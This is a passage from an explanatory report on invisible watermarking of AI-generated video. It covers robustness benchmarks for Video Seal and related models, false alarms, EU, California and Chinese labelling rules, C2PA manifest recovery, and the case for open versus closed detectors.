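Kazempourradi and colleagues compared openly available watermarks for images, audio and video. They work for Original Pictures Technologies, which develops software for tracing where content comes from. The company didn't develop any of the watermarks and has no commercial relationship with their developers.

The video tests covered Video Seal 1.0, Pixel Seal and Chunky Seal on six 1080p clips, each 2.5 seconds long, which included slow and fast motion, fine texture and animation. Each clip went through eight edits. Six were plain compression, four with H.264 (CRF 18 to 28) and two with H.265 (CRF 23 and 28). Of the other two, one halved the resolution and one cropped the picture, both followed by H.264 compression at CRF 23. These edits are much milder than the hardest ones in Meta's tests and closer to the effects of normal video sharing.

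To pass, a model had to read at least 95% of the bits after H.264 compression at CRF 23, both on average and on its worst clip.

| Model and strength | VMAF | Average bit accuracy | Worst clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Seal, 0.2 (default) | 95.5 | 0.984 | 0.949 |
| Video Seal 1.0, 0.2 (default) | 94.0 | 0.986 | 0.922 |
| Pixel Seal, 0.4 | 86.0 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Video Seal 1.0, 0.4 | 82.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
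| Video Seal 1.0, 0.7 | 66.6 | 0.997 | 0.992 |
| Video Seal 1.0, 1.1 | 54.6 | 0.954 | 0.902 |
| Chunky Seal, 0.2 (default) | 96.4 | 0.891 | 0.652 |

At default strength, Video Seal and Pixel Seal each failed the 95% requirement on one clip. But that requirement is much stricter than an operator needs to detect a known payload, which takes only 167 correct bits out of 256. Video Seal's worst clip still had about 236, and every clip had at least 167 at every strength.

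Getting every bit right matters more when the operator doesn't know the payload in advance, for example when using it to look up a manifest, because a single wrong bit changes the number being looked up. At default strength, Video Seal and Pixel Seal each returned all 256 bits correctly for only four of the six clips. An operator could raise the strength, search for the closest payload on record, or use some of the bits for an error-correcting code, which lets the decoder fix a few mistakes. TrustMark uses such a code, leaving 61 of its 100 bits for the message.

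A stronger mark isn't always more robust. Raising Video Seal's strength from 0.2 to 0.4 improved the readings, but at 1.1 they were worse than at 0.4 after every edit. Kazempourradi and colleagues explain that the codec damages such a strong pattern and that the extractor wasn't trained on one. Even the increase to 0.4 lowered VMAF, a measure of visual quality, by 12 points. The default is therefore the better starting point for detecting a known payload under ordinary compression.

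Six clips are too few to rank Pixel Seal and Video Seal reliably, and the team presents the video results as descriptive only. A second experiment used 120 five-second clips and about two dozen edits, including crops, mirroring, added borders and insertion into another video. Video Seal passed the known-payload test on 92% of the edited copies, while the four fingerprinting methods identified between 54% and 64%. Fingerprinting was the harder task, since it required finding the right clip among 443, whereas the watermark test only had to confirm an expected payload. Both approaches failed when the clip appeared as a small picture inside another video.

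Cost is unlikely to affect the choice between Pixel Seal and Video Seal. On one Nvidia A10G graphics card, Pixel Seal marked 31 frames of 1080p video a second and Video Seal marked 30. At cloud prices, marking an hour of video at 30 frames a second costs about one dollar, not counting decoding, storage or idle time.

### False alarms and sound

The benchmark found no false matches for Video Seal on six unmarked clips. The team also compared the bits read from those clips with 200 unrelated payloads, and the closest match was 154 bits, well short of the 167 needed for detection. But with only six clips, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 46%, so the claimed rate of one in a million depends on a formula that treats each bit as a coin flip.

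TrustMark shows how much the false positive rate depends on the decision rule. Its detector reports a mark whenever the error-correcting code can turn the bits into a valid message. Depending on the version of TrustMark, this detector falsely reported a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images. An image counted if the detector reported a mark in any of four copies (the original and three mild edits). Checking the same readings against the expected payload produced no false matches. Video Seal has no such detector, so operators have to compare its output with a known payload.

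Audio Seal performed best overall among the openly licensed audio methods. Its standard model read 99.7% of the bits correctly after MP3 compression at 128 kilobits per second, and its detector raised no false alarms on 46 unmarked recordings. The standard model's mark also survived conversion to telephone quality, after which the streaming version did no better than chance.

In the second experiment, which used harder edits, Audio Seal recovered its full 16-bit message from only 24% of edited copies, and from none after a change in pitch or speed. Sixteen bits are also too few for a strong payload test, since a perfect match happens by chance once in 65,536 attempts. A watermark in the soundtrack is therefore a useful addition to the one in the picture, but a weak replacement for it.

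### Deliberate removal and forgery

The results above are for ordinary edits by people who aren't trying to defeat the mark. Researchers have shown that attackers can deliberately remove and forge pixel watermarks. *Asymmetric Phase Coding Video Watermarking* (Yang and Liu, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which attackers with full access to the model forged every video watermark tested.

Anyone can download Video Seal's weights, and Fernandez and colleagues leave its security to future work. A high score for surviving compression is therefore weak evidence of how well the mark will withstand an attacker. The extractor may find no mark in a video that once carried one, or find one that someone other than the expected operator added.

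## What a mark can contribute to labelling AI video

A watermark can help show that a video passed through a particular company's software, and it can lead to a signed record of how the company made it. It can't show whether the video is truthful, and a video without a mark may still be AI-generated. Since 2 December 2026, EU law has required providers of new and older AI video generators to mark their output. The EU's code of practice generally calls for both an invisible watermark and signed metadata, and Video Seal can supply only the watermark.

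### What a detection result proves

If enough bits match a known payload, someone very probably embedded that payload in the video. Any further conclusion depends on how the operator uses the payload. If a company reserves one payload for clips from its video generator, a match is good evidence that the clip came from that generator, unless someone forged the mark. If the company marks everything its users upload, a match shows only that the clip passed through its service.

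A match doesn't show how much of the picture AI made. Meta's public image detector gives a positive result both for pictures that Meta's AI generated and for photos that it edited, according to Engadget's *Meta built an AI detection tool to ID images and video*. Someone marking video can distinguish the two by using one payload for generated clips and another for edited ones.

A match also doesn't mean the content is false. An AI-generated animation can explain a heart operation accurately. Genuine footage of a flood can mislead viewers if the caption names the wrong city. Genuine footage can also produce a match. If a company marks its videos using the public Video Seal weights, anyone can read the payload from one of its clips and embed it in a real recording of a politician to make the recording look fake.

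A missing mark is weak evidence that footage is real. Whoever made the clip may have skipped the marking step or used a different company's watermark, or an edit may have destroyed the mark. A negative result is useful mainly when the person checking knows which videos should carry the mark. A broadcaster that marks every clip it generates could use the extractor to sort its own archive, but not to authenticate a clip from a stranger.

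### What the rules require

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form so that they can be detected as AI-generated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Kazempourradi and colleagues point out that the Act names no technique and sets no threshold. A watermark is therefore one permitted method, and no particular bit accuracy guarantees compliance.

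The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July, gave systems on the market before 2 August until 2 December to comply. Systems launched later had to mark their output from the start.

A voluntary code of practice, announced in the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), gives more detail. For signatories, enforcement will focus on whether they follow the code, according to the Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). About 190 organisations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, had signed by the end of July, the Commission reports.

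The code generally requires signatories to combine digitally signed metadata with an imperceptible watermark because no single technique currently satisfies Article 50(2), according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*. The law firm PLMJ adds that fingerprinting can supplement these layers but isn't sufficient alone. The code accepts a single type of marking in some cases, including for some AI systems built into physical products. It also recommends building the watermark into the model. Video Seal can supply the watermark layer, but it doesn't follow this recommendation because it marks finished files.

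The Act separately requires people and organisations that publish deepfakes to label them clearly. The Decoder's *Muse Image is technically impressive* raises the question of whether an invisible watermark alone could satisfy the Act's labelling duty. For deepfakes it can't, because viewers can't see it. It can help only if software detects the mark and displays a label.

California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 covers generative AI providers with more than a million monthly users. An October 2025 amendment set its start date at 2 August 2026. Providers must include a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that gives, directly or through a link, the provider's name, the system and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The disclosure must be extremely hard to remove, as far as technically feasible. Providers must also give users the option of a visible label and run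 a free public detection tool. The law does not prescribe a technique. Video Seal's payload is too short to hold all these details, but it could carry an identifier that leads to them.

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels and hidden labels in the file's metadata, but only encourage watermarks.

| Rule | Status of a watermark | What Video Seal can supply | What the provider must add |
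|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | One permitted technique | A machine-readable mark | Evidence that the marking meets the Act's four criteria |
| EU code of practice | Generally required as one layer | The watermark layer | Signed metadata and a means of detection |
| California's AI Transparency Act | One permitted technique | A hidden identifier | The linked details, a public detector and an optional visible label |
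| China's labelling measures | Encouraged | An extra hidden label | Visible and metadata labels |

### How a watermark recovers a lost manifest

The two layers in the EU code work better when the watermark leads back to the signed metadata. ImmoStory AI, a company that makes AI-generated property videos, uses Video Seal 1.0 for this. Its entry in C2PA's public list of soft-binding methods describes the payload. With the steps that the C2PA standard sets out, recovery works like this:

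1. ImmoStory gives the video a 192-bit identifier, adds a 64-bit constant that is the same in all its videos, and embeds the resulting 256 bits.
2. It creates and signs a manifest for the marked file. The manifest also records the name of the watermarking method and the identifier. Marking has to come before signing because the manifest is tied to the file's exact contents, and marking changes the pixels.
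3. It stores a copy of the manifest under the identifier.
4. A social network re-encodes the video and drops the metadata.
5. Someone who finds the video runs the Video Seal 1.0 extractor. The constant shows that the payload belongs to ImmoStory, and the remaining bits give the identifier.
6. They look up the identifier, retrieve the manifest and check its signature.

The constant lets someone check for the mark without knowing the identifier in advance, by comparing only the 64 constant bits with their expected values. Requiring at least 51 of these to match keeps the false positive rate below one in a million, if bits from unmarked video behave like coin flips.

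The lookup can also still work with a few misread bits if the archive searches for the nearest identifier on record. Two random 192-bit identifiers differ in about 96 bits, so a reading with ten wrong bits would still lead to the right record.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the recovered manifest belongs to this video, because re-encoding has broken the cryptographic link between them and someone may have copied the watermark from another clip. The C2PA standard therefore forbids using a soft binding in place of the cryptographic link. Before relying on the manifest, the person checking should compare the video with the original or with any description in the manifest.

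Fingerprints can help when the watermark is gone. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that watermarks and fingerprints together covered 69% of a shared set of attacked images. They also found that adding a watermark changed an image's ISCC code, a standardised fingerprint, beyond its matching threshold in 62% of cases. An operator who uses both should therefore compute the fingerprint from the watermarked file.

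By 28 October 2026, C2PA's list had three entries for Video Seal. AIWatermark registered one in March, along with entries for Pixel Seal and Audio Seal. Reconize, which makes a Mac app for signing media, added another in August, and ImmoStory added the third in October. Meta had registered none of its methods, and neither Google nor OpenAI had an entry.

The three Video Seal entries use the same family of models but don't form one interoperable system. Each firm assigns its own identifiers, so anyone who reads the bits must still find out what they refer to. Only AIWatermark's entry gives an address where other software can look up manifests automatically.

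### Watermarking at Meta

Meta has used invisible watermarks on video since at least 2025. Its engineers built the embedder as a filter for FFmpeg, a widely used program for converting video, so they could add it to existing processing systems. Meta names Video Seal as an example of the state of the art, but doesn't identify the model it deployed.

The engineers at first saw flaws in marked videos despite high VMAF scores. They added a processing step to hide the flaws, then asked groups of people to inspect videos made with different settings. Meta concludes that the usual quality scores are not enough to judge watermarks and that manual inspection is necessary.

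When Meta launched Content Seal with Muse Image in July 2026, the watermark covered only still images. In *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026), Meta also previewed a video generator and said it planned to extend Content Seal to video "soon".

Content Seal may be related to Video Seal, but public evidence doesn't confirm it. Meta told Engadget that the version in Muse Image is proprietary and that it had previously released open-source versions of the technology, but it didn't name Video Seal or Pixel Seal. Test results for one system therefore don't show how well the other works.

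According to the launch announcement, the signal stays intact even when someone crops the picture. *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images* (Vyas and Davis, 2026) describes a Reuters test of this claim. Meta's detector recognised all 40 original images from Muse Image, but missed 22 of them (55%) after Reuters cropped them to between about a third and a half of their original size. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that the watermark should survive common edits, although heavy cropping may remove the signal.

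Forty images are enough to show a serious weakness but not to measure it precisely. The true failure rate for such crops could plausibly be between about 40% and 70%.

The test also casts doubt on Meta's claim, in an FAQ quoted by Engadget, that an image with a negative result is unlikely to have come from its AI. If someone checks 200 cropped images, 100 of them from Muse Image, and the detector misses 55 of those and flags none of the others, then 55 of the 155 images with negative results (35%) will be from Muse Image. Sarah Barrington, a researcher at UC Berkeley, told Reuters that catching even 90% of cases would be a great improvement on catching none. That is a good reason to use the detector, but not to conclude from a negative result that an image didn't come from Meta's AI.

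In March 2026, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, called on Meta to invest in stronger detection tools and do more about deceptive AI content. The Board was also concerned that Meta was "inconsistently implementing" watermarks on content from its own AI tools, Engadget reports. When Instagram later tested an optional label for creators who often post AI content, Meta had not yet answered the Board's recommendations on detection, according to Engadget's *Instagram is testing optional 'AI creator' labels*.

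On 2 December 2026, Meta introduced firmer penalties for unlabelled AI content. Facebook and Instagram now limit the reach of realistic AI-generated images, video and audio that lack a label, and stop recommending accounts that repeatedly fail to label them. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that creators can restore a post's eligibility by adding the label or asking for a review.

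Meta already required labels on realistic video and audio before the December rule added photorealistic images, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026). Meta's earlier guidance required a label on a lifelike video of people walking around a market, for instance, but not on a cartoon-style landscape.

Watermarks can help enforce the rule. Instagram will warn creators when they post if it detects watermarks or other signs of AI tools, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Facebook та Instagram каратимуть за прихований ШІ* (2026). Meta acknowledges that its detection can miss AI content and can also flag content made without AI. Creators who are wrongly flagged can now lose viewers, so the right to a review matters. Creators may get no warning if their generator adds no watermark, unless Meta finds another sign of AI.

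### Open and closed detectors

Meta's research group releases its Meta Seal models openly, while Google controls the detector for SynthID, its watermark for images and video, and works with selected partners. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI among these partners. Meta has chosen the closed approach for its own product, Content Seal.

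The main advantage of open models is that outsiders can check them. Kazempourradi and colleagues could measure Video Seal's errors because they had the weights. Small firms can also build detection into their own tools without asking Meta, as ImmoStory and Reconize have done.

Closed systems make checking harder for journalists and other outsiders. Google's and OpenAI's public detectors each recognise only their own company's content, according to the European Broadcasting Union. Content Seal doesn't work with SynthID or C2PA, Engadget reports. Someone with a suspicious clip may have to try several websites and still not learn whether it came from a generator that uses none of these marks. Some critics think Meta should have used an established system, according to AInauten's *Meta made its own AI detection system*.

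The case for closed detectors is security. An attacker with a copy of the extractor can keep altering and testing a video until the extractor reads the wrong payload. A company that runs the detector as a service can limit the number of attempts, as Meta does with a daily limit on its public tool. As noted earlier, attackers with full access could forge every video watermark tested, which is a serious argument against relying on public weights where forgery would be very harmful.

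Secrecy is only a partial defence. Google DeepMind (2024) acknowledged that SynthID isn't built to stop motivated adversaries directly. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite a proof that attackers can remove invisible pixel watermarks by adding noise to an image and then reconstructing it. This attack doesn't require access to the detector.

A company that wants some of the advantages of both openness and secrecy can retrain Video Seal with the public code and keep its own weights private. Outsiders could still study the method, and the company could offer a detection service with usage limits. But outsiders could no longer check the company's model independently, and the company would need to test whether attacks developed on the public weights still work against it.

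### Watermarks or signed metadata

Meta's engineers call invisible watermarking a "superior alternative" to metadata tags and visible marks. Google supports both C2PA and SynthID, as Massin explains.

The case for requiring both signed metadata and a watermark is stronger than for requiring either alone, because they fail in different ways. A rule that required only signed metadata would miss many videos on social media. If only a watermark were required, viewers would get a short identifier with little proof of who added it.

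The objection to requiring both a watermark and a signed manifest is cost, particularly for small companies, which make up about half of the code's signatories. A provider has to embed the watermark, sign the manifest and keep the lookup service running for as long as people may want to check its videos. Free models reduce the cost of embedding. ImmoStory's entry in C2PA's list describes Video Seal as its second marking layer under Article 50(2), and AIDR Studio uses Sony's open SilentCipher watermark in the same way for AI-generated speech.
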